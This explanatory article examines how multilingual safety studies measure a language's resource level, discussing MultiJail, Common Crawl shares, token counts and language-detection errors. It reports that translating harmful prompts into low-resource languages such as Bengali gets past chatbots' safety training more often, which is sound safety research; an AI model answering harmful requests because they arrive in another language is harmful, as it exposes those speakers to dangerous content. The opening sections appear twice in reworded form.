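# Measuring language resource level in multilingual safety studies

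## What resource level means and why safety studies measure it

Resource level is the amount of text, labelled data or other material that exists for a language. Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues (2026), in *BYOL*, a Microsoft project to extend language models to neglected languages, estimate that fewer than 100 of the world's 7,000 or more languages have enough digital text to matter much in training. Safety researchers care about resource level because they repeatedly find in tests that a chatbot that refuses a harmful request in English is more likely to answer it in Bengali.

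The cause could lie in either of two stages of training. In pretraining, a model acquires its languages by learning to predict what comes next in a vast body of text, much of it from the web. Researchers count this text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In safety training, which comes later, developers show the model examples of good responses, or reward it for the responses that people prefer, until it declines harmful requests. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, point out that pretraining covers many languages while work on safety training has concentrated on English. A model can therefore become fluent in a language without being trained to refuse harmful requests in it.

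To measure the pattern, researchers give a model the same harmful prompts in several languages and record the unsafe rate, the percentage of prompts that get a response judged unsafe. Plotting that rate against resource level gives a dose–response curve, a term from pharmacology. Here the dose is the language's resource level, and the claim is that the unsafe rate falls as resource level rises.

Comparing a language's resource level to a drug dose is useful, but a pharmacologist decides how much of the drug each patient gets and knows what is in the pill, while safety researchers usually study existing languages and look up a number for each one. That number is a proxy, a quantity they can observe in place of one they can't, and researchers use several different proxies.

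### The MultiJail curve

The best-known curve of unsafe responses against resource level comes from Deng and colleagues, who started with a small pilot. They took 15 harmful English prompts from OpenAI's report on GPT-4, used Google Translate to translate them into 30 languages, and gave the translations to ChatGPT. They measured resource level by Common Crawl share, the percentage of pages in a large public web archive whose main language is the given one. Languages above 1% were classed as high-resource, those between 0.1% and 1% as medium, and those below 0.1% as low, with ten languages in each tier. The average unsafe rate rose from about 11% in the high tier to 55% in the low tier.

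Fifteen prompts is very few, so MultiJail adds 300 from a collection that Anthropic had gathered by paying people to attack its models' safeguards, for a total of 315.

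## What resource level means and why safety studies measure it

Resource level is the amount of text, labelled data or other material that exists for a language. *BYOL* (Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft project to extend language models to neglected languages, estimates that fewer than 100 of the world's 7,000 or more languages have enough digital text to matter much in training. Safety researchers care about resource level because, in their tests, chatbots are more likely to answer a harmful request in a lower-resource language such as Bengali than the same request in English.

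The cause could lie in either of two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns languages by predicting what comes next in a vast body of text, much of it from the web. Researchers count this text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In safety training, which comes later, developers show the model examples of good responses, or reward it for the responses that people prefer, until it declines harmful requests. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) points out that pretraining covers many languages, while work on safety training has concentrated on English. A model can therefore become fluent in a language without being trained to refuse harmful requests in it.

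To measure how safety varies with resource level, researchers give a model the same set of harmful prompts in several languages and record the unsafe rate, which is the percentage of prompts that get a response judged unsafe. Plotting that rate against resource level gives a dose–response curve, a term from pharmacology. The dose here is the resource level, and the claim is that the unsafe rate falls as the dose rises.

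Comparing resource level to a drug dose is useful, but it assumes that researchers set the level and know what it consists of, as a pharmacologist does with a pill. Safety researchers usually don't control the resource level, so they look up a number for each language. That number is a proxy, a quantity they can observe in place of one they can't, and studies use several different ones.

### The MultiJail curve

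Deng and colleagues produced an early and much-reused comparison of safety across resource levels, starting with a small pilot. They took 15 harmful English prompts from OpenAI's report on GPT-4, translated them into 30 languages with Google Translate and gave them to ChatGPT. They measured resource level by Common Crawl share, the percentage of pages in a large public web archive whose main language is the given one. Languages above 1% counted as high-resource, those between 0.1% and 1% as medium, and those below 0.1% as low, with ten languages in each tier. The average rate of unsafe responses rose from about 11% in the high tier to 55% in the low one.

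Because the pilot had only 15 prompts, the researchers built a larger dataset, MultiJail. It combines those 15 with 300 from a dataset of attempts to draw harmful output from Anthropic's models, for a total of 315. Native speakers translated all of them into nine languages, three per resource tier: Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese (high), Arabic, Korean and Thai (medium), and Bengali, Swahili and Javanese (low). The researchers gave the prompts to the 2023 versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4 as plain questions. They then translated the responses back into English and had them labelled by GPT-4, whose labels had agreed closely with those of human raters in the pilot.

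| Average unsafe rate (%) | English, for reference | High tier | Medium tier | Low tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.63 | 4.34 | 11.32 | 14.92 |
| GPT-4 | 0.95 | 3.60 | 4.13 | 10.16 |

The often-repeated finding that speakers of low-resource languages are about three times as likely to encounter harmful content comes from comparing the high and low tiers in these rows. ChatGPT's rate rises most between the high and medium tiers, while GPT-4's barely changes there and rises most between medium and low. Both models get worse as web share falls, but a single slope would hide where each one does. Each average also covers only three languages, so one bad result, such as Bengali's 28.25% for ChatGPT, can shift a whole tier's average.

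The direction of the trend across resource tiers matters more than the exact rates. ChatGPT's unsafe rate in the low-resource tier was 55% in the pilot and 14.92% in the full set, with the same tier cut-offs. Machine translation explains little of this difference. When Deng and colleagues replaced the human translations with machine translations, the average over the nine languages rose from 10.19% to 11.15%. The pilot used more languages, and its prompts were designed to get past safety training, which probably explains most of the difference.

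The unsafe rate also depends on how a study handles irrelevant responses. Deng and colleagues sorted responses into safe, unsafe and invalid, where an invalid response is incoherent or unrelated to the question, and divided the unsafe ones by the total. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, removed irrelevant responses before dividing. Removing them would raise GPT-4's low-tier average only from 10.16% to about 10.8%, but it can reverse the trend for a weaker model. Deng and colleagues also tested Llama2-chat, an open model from Meta, and found unsafe rates of 2.22% in the high tier and 1.69% in the low tier. A third of its low-tier responses were invalid, and without the invalid responses the rates become roughly 2.4% and 2.5%. The original difference is only five responses, with 945 in each tier, which is too small to support a conclusion either way. Still, counting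 invalid responses in the total makes a model that produces nonsense in Swahili look safer, so readers need to know which definition a study used.

The models in the table are long out of date, but the pattern seems to have continued. In *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) reviewed 50 studies and concluded that the gap persists. The tiers are also still in use. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) sorts its ten test languages exactly as MultiJail did.

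### Four things the dose could be

Deng and colleagues justified their measure by noting that Common Crawl is the main source of pretraining text for most models. They are therefore using a language's web share as a proxy for its amount of pretraining text. Other studies use other measures, often without explaining why the quantity they measure should relate to safety. Researchers need to decide what resource level represents before choosing a measure, because the same curve of safety against resource level supports different conclusions depending on that decision.

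| What the dose might be | What a curve would help to support | Usual stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| Text seen in pretraining | Causal: more text in a language would make a model safer in it | Pretraining tokens, if the developer publishes them; otherwise Common Crawl share |
| Safety-training examples in the language | Causal: models refuse in the languages in which developers taught them to refuse | None |
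| Labelled data and research attention | Institutional: languages that researchers neglect end up with weaker protection | Joshi class |
| People exposed | Moral: unsafe responses do more harm where they reach more people | Number of speakers |

Scarce pretraining text could make a model less safe in a low-resource language. A model trained on little Hausa, for example, may represent the language badly, so that its representation of a harmful Hausa request isn't close enough to those of the English requests it learnt to refuse. If so, adding Hausa text to the pretraining data should lower the rate of unsafe responses.

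Shen and colleagues provide the most informative evidence on this, though it is mixed. They first tested the base version of Llama 2, which has had pretraining but no safety training. It gave harmful responses at similar rates in high-resource languages (77.4%) and low-resource ones (80.4%). In Meta's safety-trained version, the rates were 35.6% and 57.0%, so the gap grew from three points to more than twenty. Some widening is unsurprising, because a model that refuses almost nothing can't refuse much more often in one language than in another. Still, the gap appears during safety training, and the most obvious explanation is a shortage of safety examples in the low-resource languages.

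Shen and colleagues tested that suspicion. They machine-translated one set of safety examples into five high-resource and five low-resource languages, so that every language had the same number, and trained the base model on all of them. The rate of harmful responses fell to 57.4% in the high-resource languages but only to 70.6% in the low-resource ones. Because the results differed despite equal amounts of safety training data, they concluded that the bottleneck was scarce text in pretraining.

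This is a good argument, but it has a weakness. The examples were equal in number, but a machine translator probably writes worse Kamba than French, so the low-resource languages may have had poorer examples. The follow-up also supports the argument less than Shen and colleagues suggest. They repeated the safety training on ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with further pretraining on text in many languages, including low-resource ones. The harmful rate fell from 70.6% to 68.2% in the low-resource group, which they take as a sign that more text helps. But it also fell by 2.4 points in the high-resource group, from 57.4% to 55.0%, so the extra text did not narrow the 13.2-point gap that the amount of pretraining text is meant to explain.

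The claim about safety-training examples is that a model refuses harmful requests in the languages where its developers taught it to. Some of the evidence comes from MultiJail, in which Deng and colleagues tested SeaLLM-v2, a model given extra training in Southeast Asian languages, including Thai, Vietnamese and Javanese. Its unsafe rate was 6.03% in Javanese, compared with 12.70% in Korean and 18.73% in Arabic, although Korean and Arabic belong to a higher resource tier. Deliberate training can therefore overturn the order that web share predicts. This result doesn't show whether pretraining or fine-tuning was responsible, because the developers had added the Southeast Asian languages in both.

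*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) measures how much of the internal signal that accompanies a model's refusals in English remains when a harmful prompt is in Twi, Hausa, Amharic or Swahili. For most pairs of language and model, less than 10% of the signal remained. The paper also reports that a model represents a literal translation and a culturally adapted version of a prompt almost identically, and infers that models encode the harmful idea without connecting it to refusal. If so, the models lack safety training in these languages rather than comprehension. The inference is a stretch, however, because a model could treat two Twi wordings alike without understanding either as well as it would the English.

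None of the common measures of resource level (Common Crawl share, pretraining tokens, Joshi class and speaker numbers) captures how many safety examples a model saw in a given language. Outsiders can't always look the number up, either. Shen and colleagues note that Meta didn't disclose which languages its safety data for Llama 2 covered. Lists of supported languages don't supply the number, because a language can be on the list without anyone ever having written a safety example in it. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes guard models, separate systems that screen prompts and responses, whose stated coverage is 17 and 119 languages, and points out that multilingual data of this kind relies heavily on machine translation from English.

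Researchers who do the safety training themselves know how much safety data each language received, and that amount needn't follow the resource tiers. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* used English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali for training, so Bengali, from the low tier, had safety data while Italian, from the high tier, had none. Developers of commercial models probably put more safety effort into languages with a lot of text. In that case, the slope of a curve against web share partly reflects differences in safety data that nobody outside the company can see. Lemofouet and colleagues list uneven pretraining coverage and a shortage of native-language preference data (records of which response people preferred) as separate causes of the gap, but the usual curves can't distinguish between them.

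Labelled data and research attention are thought to affect safety less directly. Labelled data is text that people have annotated, for example by marking which comments are abusive. The usual proxy is the Joshi class, one of six classes from 0 to 5 to which Joshi and colleagues assigned languages in 2020 according to their labelled and unlabelled data. The assumption is that annotated datasets go together with researchers, tests and people who complain when a product misbehaves, and that these together produce protection, even though a dataset of parsed Finnish sentences would not itself make a chatbot refuse anything.

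Differences in how much attention safety researchers give each language could help explain differences in safety. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 and found a wide and growing gap in attention between English and all other languages. But plotting safety against Joshi class wouldn't show that attention makes models safer, because languages with many researchers also tend to have a lot of text, and the classes don't measure how much safety research a language gets.

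People exposed is a different sort of candidate altogether, because here the number isn't meant to cause the unsafe rate. It's meant to say how much the rate matters. The relevant sum is roughly

*unsafe responses received = speakers × share of them who use the model in that language × harmful requests per user × unsafe rate*

and a count of speakers supplies only the first factor. The second can vary a great deal. Zamir and colleagues report that fewer than 4% of people in Malawi speak English, so most Malawians can't simply switch languages when a chatbot handles Chichewa badly. Bilingual users elsewhere can.

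One might also reject weighting by number of speakers. *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2025) presents the gap to policymakers as a problem for many languages outside a small, globally dominant group. Someone who thinks developers owe every speaker equal protection will care about the unsafe rate in each of those languages, however few people speak it. Speaker numbers help decide where to act first, but they don't settle whether a high unsafe rate in a small language is acceptable.

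### Bengali and Icelandic

Number of speakers and amount of web text can give very different pictures of a language's resource level. Deng and colleagues put Bengali in their low tier because it makes up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, although they give it 285 million native speakers. By contrast, Zamir and colleagues plotted the amount of web text in each language against its number of speakers and identified Icelandic as a language with a small population and a strong presence on the web.

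If safety depends on the amount of pretraining text, Bengali should be at risk despite its many speakers, and Icelandic should be safer than its few speakers would suggest. If safety depends on the number of speakers instead, Bengali should be among the safest languages. Of the ten languages in MultiJail, however, Bengali had the highest unsafe rate for both ChatGPT and GPT-4. One language can't refute a trend, but this result is a clear warning against treating speaker numbers as a cause. Neither MultiJail nor the pilot included Icelandic, so they don't test the prediction about it.

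Speaker count works well as a measure of exposure. If the two languages had the same unsafe rate, far more people would still be at risk in Bengali, and a developer with money to fix only one language would have a strong reason to start there. This doesn't support the idea that Bengali's size explains its unsafe rate. A study that moves from "many people speak this language" to "models should handle it well" has replaced a moral claim with a causal one, which is easy to miss because both claims use the same speaker count.

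A language's position on any of the usual resource scales doesn't show how much safety training a model received in that language. A company might write thousands of safety examples in Bengali because the market is large, or none because annotators are hard to find. Either choice could change the rate of unsafe responses in Bengali without changing the language's measured resource level.

### The trouble with "low-resource"

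*The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (Nigatu et al., 2024) argues, roughly, that the problem lies in the term "low-resource" itself. Nigatu and colleagues searched the literature on language technology for papers that use "low-resource" or "under-resource", drew a random sample of 150 that study actual low-resource languages, and read each one to see what its authors meant by the term.

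They found that authors used the one label for four kinds of condition. Some meant socio-political circumstances, such as poverty or a language's exclusion from schools and government. Some meant a lack of resources in the narrow sense of speakers, linguists, researchers and access to devices. Others meant missing artifacts, which include data, software and written descriptions of the language. The fourth condition, which ran through the other three, was agency, or how much say a community has over the technology that others build for its language. Even authors who agreed that the problem was data disagreed about which data. A lack of labelled data was the most common criterion, at 39.8%, while a lack of data available online accounted for 6.9%. MultiJail, which relies on web shares, therefore uses the label in a minority sense, and readers from elsewhere in the field may well misunderstand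 it.

The title of Nigatu and colleagues' paper refers to Zeno's paradox, in which Achilles can never catch a tortoise that had a head start. They apply it to languages that keep gaining resources while the standard for "high-resource" keeps rising. The comparison is literal when resource level is measured by share of web text. If the amount of Swahili on the web doubles but everything else doubles too, Swahili stays in the low tier.

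Their strongest evidence comes from comparing pairs of languages in the same Joshi class. For example, Cherokee is endangered, with around 2,000 speakers, while Kalaallisut has about 50,000 and is the official language of Greenland, yet Cherokee has better digital support. Collecting more text from the few remaining Cherokee speakers wouldn't address that language's main problem, but more digital text is a sensible aim for Kalaallisut. A low tier on the curve may therefore pool languages that are badly off for unrelated reasons, and its average unsafe rate may then have no single explanation. Lemofouet and colleagues similarly criticize earlier reviews of multilingual safety for folding African languages into a generic "low-resource" group.

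A safety study can use the term "low-resource" without a field-wide definition, as long as it states the one quantity it uses to measure resource level and makes claims that fit that quantity. Deng and colleagues meet the first requirement, since anyone can check a language against their cut-offs of 1% and 0.1%. Shen and colleagues do less well, because they define the distinction by the general amount of linguistic resources available and borrow their groups from a translation project. Nigatu and colleagues accept that precise terms are hard to apply when a study covers many languages, but they ask that each paper at least state clearly what it means by "low-resource".

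Researchers could also reply that the four conditions are connected. Poverty limits access to computers, which limits text online, which limits what developers can train on, so a measure of web text partly captures the other conditions. Nigatu and colleagues agree about these links, but they only justify using web share for prediction. If web share correlates with poverty and a lack of linguists and safety data, it may be a good guide to where a model will fail, but for the same reason it can't show which of those factors caused the failure. That is enough for a researcher who wants to warn users, but one who wants to tell a developer what to fund needs an experiment that changes one factor and holds the others constant.

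In the meantime, an easy improvement is to state the measure in the finding. "GPT-4 was less safe in low-resource languages" can be read in all four ways. "GPT-4's average unsafe rate was 10.16% across three languages that each make up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl" is clumsier, but readers can check it and see that it isn't about safety data, researchers or speakers.

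## Using a language's share of Common Crawl

Common Crawl is a non-profit organisation that collects pages from across the web and publishes them as an archive about once a month. A language's share is therefore its share of one particular archive. Common Crawl describes each archive as a sample of the web and tries to make each one representative on its own. According to Common Crawl, the August 2026 archive holds 2.14 billion pages, so even a language with a 0.1% share would have more than two million pages.

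Since August 2018, Common Crawl has used Compact Language Detector 2 (CLD2) to identify the languages on its HTML pages (not PDFs or other files). CLD2 can recognise 160 languages and report up to three per page, with the proportion of text in each, but the monthly statistics count only the first. For example, the page in Common Crawl's sample record is 93% Chinese and 5% English, so it adds one page to the Chinese total and none to the English total. This seems reasonable for such a page, but the statistics would barely count a language that people write mostly in comments beneath English articles.

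### Looking up a share

Common Crawl keeps the figures in languages.csv, part of its "statistics" dataset on Hugging Face. Each crawl's name contains its year and week, so CC-MAIN-2026-12 dates from March 2026. Anyone citing a share should also name the crawl so that others can repeat the lookup. Deng and colleagues listed the tier of each language in their pilot but not its share, so readers can't tell from the paper how close Bengali was to the 0.1% cutoff.

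Two recent papers give data for checking whether the MultiJail languages still belong in their tiers. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a test of how well models command 30 languages, gives shares from the March 2026 crawl. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) re-sorts English and the 30 languages of Deng and colleagues' pilot, using the same cut-offs but the shares of November 2024. A dash in the table marks a language that M-GATE doesn't cover.

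| Language | MultiJail tier, 2023 | Tier by November 2024 share | Share in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Reference | Reference | 41.06% |
| Chinese | High | High | 4.99% |
| Italian | High | High | – |
| Vietnamese | High | High | – |
| Arabic | Medium | Medium | 0.65% |
| Korean | Medium | Medium | 0.84% |
| Thai | Medium | Medium | 0.37% |
| Bengali | Low | Medium | – |
| Swahili | Low | Low | – |
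| Javanese | Low | Low | – |

Bengali's share has risen above 0.1%, which moves it into the medium tier. Vietnamese was still above 1% in November 2024. Indonesian, a pilot language not included in MultiJail, has risen from the medium tier to the high tier, with a share of 1.10% in March 2026. M-GATE covers 11 of the 30 pilot languages, and Indonesian is the only one whose 2026 share would put it in a different tier.

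A separate count by W3Techs, a company that surveys the technology behind websites, also shows Bengali rising, from under 0.1% to 0.1%, though it counts sites instead of pages. Common Crawl changed its methods over the same period, which could have moved some shares. Thom Vaughan, an engineer there, reported in September 2025 that it had added more than 4,700 non-English addresses to its crawler's starting list since October 2024. But Bengali was already above the threshold in November 2024, only a month after that work began, so the new addresses are very unlikely to be the reason.

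The Indonesian result is slightly less certain. Indonesian and Malay are so similar that volunteers labelling lines of web text for a recent benchmark gave some lines both labels. Indonesian's share is 1.10%, so the result could change if even a small proportion of the pages counted as Indonesian are actually Malay.

Deng and colleagues may still have put Bengali in the right tier, because the models they tested in 2023 were trained on older pages, and the tier should reflect how much Bengali there was when developers gathered the data. Yoo and colleagues follow the same logic by using the November 2024 statistics for a model released in April 2025. Developers usually pool many crawls, so an average over the years before a model's release would probably be better than any single month. Even so, a single crawl from roughly the right period is much better than a list of tiers from 2023.

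Researchers still copy that list, as the self-distillation study did. Yoo and colleagues use both the old tiers and the new ones. They count Bengali as medium-resource when they sort their full set of languages, but as low-resource when they list the MultiJail languages. Either choice is defensible alone, since the first follows newer data and the second follows the dataset, but a reader comparing results across the paper could easily miss that Bengali's category changes.

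### Where 1% and 0.1% come from

Deng and colleagues took their cut-offs from Lai and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT in many languages in *ChatGPT Beyond English* (2023). Bang and colleagues had used the same cut-offs a couple of months earlier in another broad evaluation of ChatGPT. Both cut-offs are powers of ten, and Deng and colleagues give no reason for them beyond the precedent. They are fine for sorting languages in a table, but they are no reason to think that a model's behavior changes when a language passes 0.1%.

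Lai and colleagues also had a fourth tier, extremely low-resource, for languages below 0.01%. Deng and colleagues left it out, so their low-resource tier has no lower limit and covers a very wide range. It would include both Tamil and Fijian, although in M-GATE's figures Tamil has 0.049% of pages and Fijian 0.0001%, a difference of about 490 times. Nine of M-GATE's 30 languages would fall into Lai and colleagues' fourth tier.

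Burkert and colleagues themselves use judgement rather than fixed cut-offs to sort 30 languages into three tiers of ten. They draw on three measures: a language's share of Common Crawl, a scale of its digital support (such as fonts and spell-checkers), and a scale of its standing in public institutions. Korean and Arabic are in the top tier, although Czech and Indonesian have larger shares of Common Crawl and are in the middle tier. Khmer, with a share of 0.009%, is in the middle tier, while Kyrgyz, with 0.013%, is in the bottom tier. Ten of the 30 languages would change tier under the cut-offs of 1% and 0.1%.

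Icelandic has a strong web presence for its number of speakers, but it accounts for only 0.038% of pages in Common Crawl, which is less than Tamil and well inside MultiJail's low tier. Common Crawl share isn't divided by population, so researchers who want to treat Icelandic as a well-resourced language need a measure that is.

Burkert and colleagues put Korean and Arabic in the top tier because the leading AI companies invest in post-training (the training that follows pretraining, including safety training) and evaluation specifically for them. This is sensible for a benchmark of grammar and translation, but in a safety study it would be a mistake, or at least need a warning. This investment may well include safety work, so a researcher who put such languages in the top tier and then found that tier safer would have assumed part of the conclusion. Common Crawl share is a cruder measure,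 but it avoids this problem because a company's safety work on Korean doesn't change the number of Korean pages.

### The case for the measure

A language's share of Common Crawl is free to look up, it is defined the same way for every language, and readers can check it in a few minutes. Companies rarely publish how much text in each language their models were trained on. A new crawl comes out almost every month, and the October 2026 archive is already available.

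A language's Common Crawl share also predicts well how accurately models translate it. Burkert and colleagues had more than 50 models translate English sentences into 29 languages and back, and compared the results with the originals. Translation quality correlated at 0.86 with the logarithm of a language's share, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. (On a logarithmic scale, the step from 0.01% to 0.1% counts as much as the step from 1% to 10%.) This is evidence about skill in a language rather than safety, but the share wouldn't predict translation this well if it were mostly noise.

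Critics often say that Common Crawl gives a distorted picture of the web, and Common Crawl admits that its data has always leaned towards English. OBDILCI, an observatory of linguistic diversity on the internet, gives very different estimates from Common Crawl's in *www state of multilingualism*. It gives one set of percentages for the whole web and another for sites in Tranco, a ranking of popular websites.

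| Language | Common Crawl, March 2026 | OBDILCI, whole web | OBDILCI, popular sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 41.06% | 20.08% | 21.77% |
| Chinese | 4.99% | 19.04% | 2.77% |
| Indonesian | 1.10% | 2.02% | 1.79% |
| Korean | 0.84% | 0.87% | 1.62% |
| Arabic | 0.65% | 3.65% | 1.60% |
| Thai | 0.37% | 0.67% | 1.03% |
| Tagalog | 0.010% | 0.76% | 0.22% |

On the whole-web figures, Bengali has 1.48% of pages and would be a high-resource language, while Italian (0.99%) and Vietnamese (0.95%) would drop to the medium tier. On the figures for popular sites, Bengali falls back to 0.33% and the other two return to the high tier. There is no single true share of the web to compare Common Crawl against, because a language's share depends heavily on which sites a researcher counts.

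Common Crawl's skewed sampling of the web matters much more when a study uses a language's share to measure its presence online than when it uses the share as a proxy for pretraining text. If Common Crawl misses most of the Bengali web, that text will also be missing from the data of a model trained on Common Crawl. Bengali's share of the crawl is therefore a better guide to the model's training data than its share of the whole web would be.

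### Errors in the language labels

The best evidence on how often CLD2 misidentifies languages comes from Common Crawl's own researchers. In *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) had volunteers, mostly native speakers who work in language technology, label the language of lines of web text. They then ran eight language detectors on the resulting test set of 373,230 lines in 109 languages. They scored each detector by F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if the detector finds most of the text in a language and rarely puts that label on anything else.

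CLD2 averaged 79.3 over the 68 languages in the set that it can recognise. This was the best result of the eight, so Common Crawl hasn't simply picked a bad tool. Over all 109 languages it averaged 49.5, because a detector scores zero on any language it can't recognise. On a set of clean, professionally translated sentences, it scored 87.8 over the 105 languages it covers there. The two sets contain different languages, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but Ortiz Suarez and colleagues conclude that the usual tests overestimate how well detectors do on web text.

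The average score of 79.3 does not mean that a fifth of Common Crawl's labels are false. The lines in the test average about 215 characters, while Common Crawl runs CLD2 on whole pages, which usually contain more evidence. However, the researchers used existing detectors to find text for the volunteers to mark, since nobody could search billions of pages by hand for a language like Dagbani. The test therefore excludes text that no detector recognises, which probably makes the scores too high for small languages. The average also gives every language equal weight, so it is a poor measure of the accuracy of the English or Chinese share.

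Detector errors distort the figures for small languages most. Maltese has 0.003% of pages, which in an archive of 2.14 billion is about 64,000. French has 4.61%, or about 99 million. If the detector labelled just one French page in 3,000 as Maltese, those 33,000 pages would make up about half of the Maltese total, while the French total would barely change. Common Crawl's *CommonLID* (2026), a blog post announcing the benchmark, gives examples of such errors, including a scrap of French from a holiday-rental review that a detector labelled as Maltese and an English citation about Nigerian states that was labelled as Dagbani.

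Errors can also make a language's share too low. Burkert and colleagues warn that Common Crawl probably undercounts languages in non-Latin scripts, such as Khmer, Tigrinya and Assamese. CLD2 may not recognize every language on its list, either. In *Doubt about supported languages in CC*, a reply on Common Crawl's mailing list, Sebastian (2023) pointed out that CLD2's developers hadn't trained it for all the languages it defines. Most of the world's languages aren't on the list, so they have no share in the statistics. Common Crawl may still contain pages in those languages, which CLD2 may have labeled as another language or left unlabeled.

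There is less published evidence on what the labelled pages in a small language are like. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues cite a 2022 audit by Kreutzer and colleagues, which found that the automatic labels in many large text collections were inaccurate. Greenstone, a digital-library project from New Zealand, went through a year of Common Crawl data, more than 11.4 billion addresses, and found 38,724 labelled as Māori. It discarded 10,290 of them, or 27%, set aside another 2,751 as doubtful, and kept about two-thirds. A project can discard an address for reasons other than a wrong label, so 27% isn't an error rate. But the original count would still have been a poor estimate of the amount of usable Māori on the web.

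Errors in a language's measured share don't matter very much for most languages if a safety study uses only three tiers. No plausible error would move Chinese out of the high tier, and a Fijian share that was wrong by a factor of ten would still be far below 0.1%. Languages near a cut-off could end up in the wrong tier. These include Indonesian and may well include Bengali and Vietnamese. Errors matter much more in a study that plots each language's exact share, since an error that leaves Fijian in its tier could still move it a long way along the axis.

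### What a page count leaves out

Even with perfect labels, the share would count pages rather than the amount of text models can learn from. In *FineWeb2* (2025), a filtered collection of text from Common Crawl, Lithuanian and Bosnian each have about 9.1 billion words, with Lithuanian very slightly ahead. But Bosnian has 58% more pages, with 21.2 million documents to Lithuanian's 13.5 million.

Common Crawl records the number of bytes of text on each page and the proportion in each language, so a researcher could partly correct the shares by adding up text instead of pages, which would count a page's second and third languages. This takes more work than using the published page shares, and byte counts have their own bias, because a Bengali letter takes three bytes in the standard encoding and an English letter takes one. It would still improve a study that depends on the order of two languages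 with similar shares.

A page count also doesn't reflect what the pages contain. A machine-translated product listing counts as much as an essay by a native speaker. In a language with few original pages, translated listings could make up a large part of the total, and adding more would raise the language's share without teaching a model much about how people talk. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues note that most of the available training text for under-served languages is religious. A model trained on little besides the Bible in a language isn't well prepared to recognise a request for help with fraud.

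After downloading the archive, developers remove duplicates, spam and pages that look poorly written, and these filters may remove more of one language than another. They also add books, computer code and text that they have licensed or collected themselves. Yoo and colleagues studied Qwen3-32B, which comes from a Chinese company, and they think Chinese probably makes up more of its training text than of Common Crawl. If so, a curve for Qwen puts Chinese too far to the left. A language's share of Common Crawl can therefore be a better proxy for one company's models than for another's.

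A language's share can also fall while its number of pages grows. Suppose Bengali makes up 0.105% of a crawl, and over the next year the number of Bengali pages rises by 10% while the whole archive grows by 20%. Bengali's share falls to about 0.096%, which drops it out of the medium tier even though it has more pages than before. Conversely, if the number of English pages falls, every other language's share rises slightly even if it adds no pages.

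Researchers can guard against this by checking the number of pages as well as the percentage, which is particularly useful in a study that follows a language over several years. But archives differ in size from month to month, so a rise in the page count may only mean that Common Crawl collected more pages overall. Neither figure shows how much Bengali a particular model was trained on, which depends on how many archives its developer used and how much text it kept from them.

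## Counting the training text a model has seen

Of the measures in use, the number of pretraining tokens a model processed in a language comes closest to measuring its exposure to that language. Two companies can start from the same raw archives and train on very different amounts of Bengali. Token counts reflect this difference, unlike Common Crawl share, because they depend on what each developer does with the archives, including how often it repeats each source.

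Even an exact count would measure how much of a language a model has seen, not how well the model has learned it. Zamir and colleagues note that a model's performance in a language also depends on the writing system and on how much carries over from other languages. A model trained on a lot of Bengali may do better in Assamese, which uses nearly the same script, than one would expect from the amount of Assamese in its training data.

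The bigger obstacle is that outsiders rarely know how much text in each language a model was trained on. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes pretraining data as a trade secret for the strongest models. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only slightly better documented. Their developers often reveal little about the data beyond the total number of tokens, according to *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), a report on a Swiss family of models. A safety researcher can't work out from that total how much of the text was in Bengali, for example.

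### What developers have published

Some developers have published training data figures by language, but in different units. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 put English at about 93% of the training data by word count. Meta's 2023 paper on Llama 2 put it at about 90% by document count, and listed other languages only if they exceeded 0.005%. The developers of BLOOM and XGLM, two multilingual models from 2022, reported sizes in bytes, as Arnett, Chang and Bergen (2024) note in *A Bit of a Problem*. Researchers need to convert these figures to the same unit before comparing them.

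Apertus is the best recent example of a model whose training text can be counted by language. Hernández-Cano and colleagues trained two versions, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, about 40% of them in languages other than English. Their breakdown of the multilingual web text covers only the 40 largest languages and counts documents rather than tokens. But they also released the data and the code that prepares it, so anyone with enough computing power can count the tokens in any of the 1,811 languages.

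For *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) continued pretraining the original models, using roughly 4 trillion more tokens for the smaller model and 2 trillion for the larger. Those tokens include pieces of images and audio, so adding them to the original 15 trillion would overstate the amount of text.

Apertus also shows why an exact token count wouldn't be enough to identify the cause of a safety gap. Hernández-Cano and colleagues built toxicity filters for English and eight other large languages, and removed the worst-scoring 5% of documents in each. They applied no quality or toxicity filter outside the 20 best-resourced languages. If Apertus turned out to be safer in French than in Swahili, the reason could be that it was trained on more French text or that its French text was cleaner.

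### Using a public corpus instead

When a developer publishes nothing about its training text, researchers usually substitute a large public collection, assuming that the developer's own is similar. *FineWeb2* is a natural choice because it covers more than 1,000 languages. It draws on almost 100 Common Crawl archives, from the summer of 2013 to April 2024, which smooths out month-to-month variation between crawls.

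Zamir and colleagues base the resource tiers in *BYOL* on FineWeb2's word counts.

| Tier | Words in FineWeb2 | How *BYOL* would serve the language |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme-low | Up to 5 million | Translate into English, run the model, translate back |
| Low | 5 million to 2 billion | Continue pretraining in the language |
| Mid | 2 billion to 100 billion | Fine-tune lightly for particular tasks |
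| High | More than 100 billion | Existing models already support it well |

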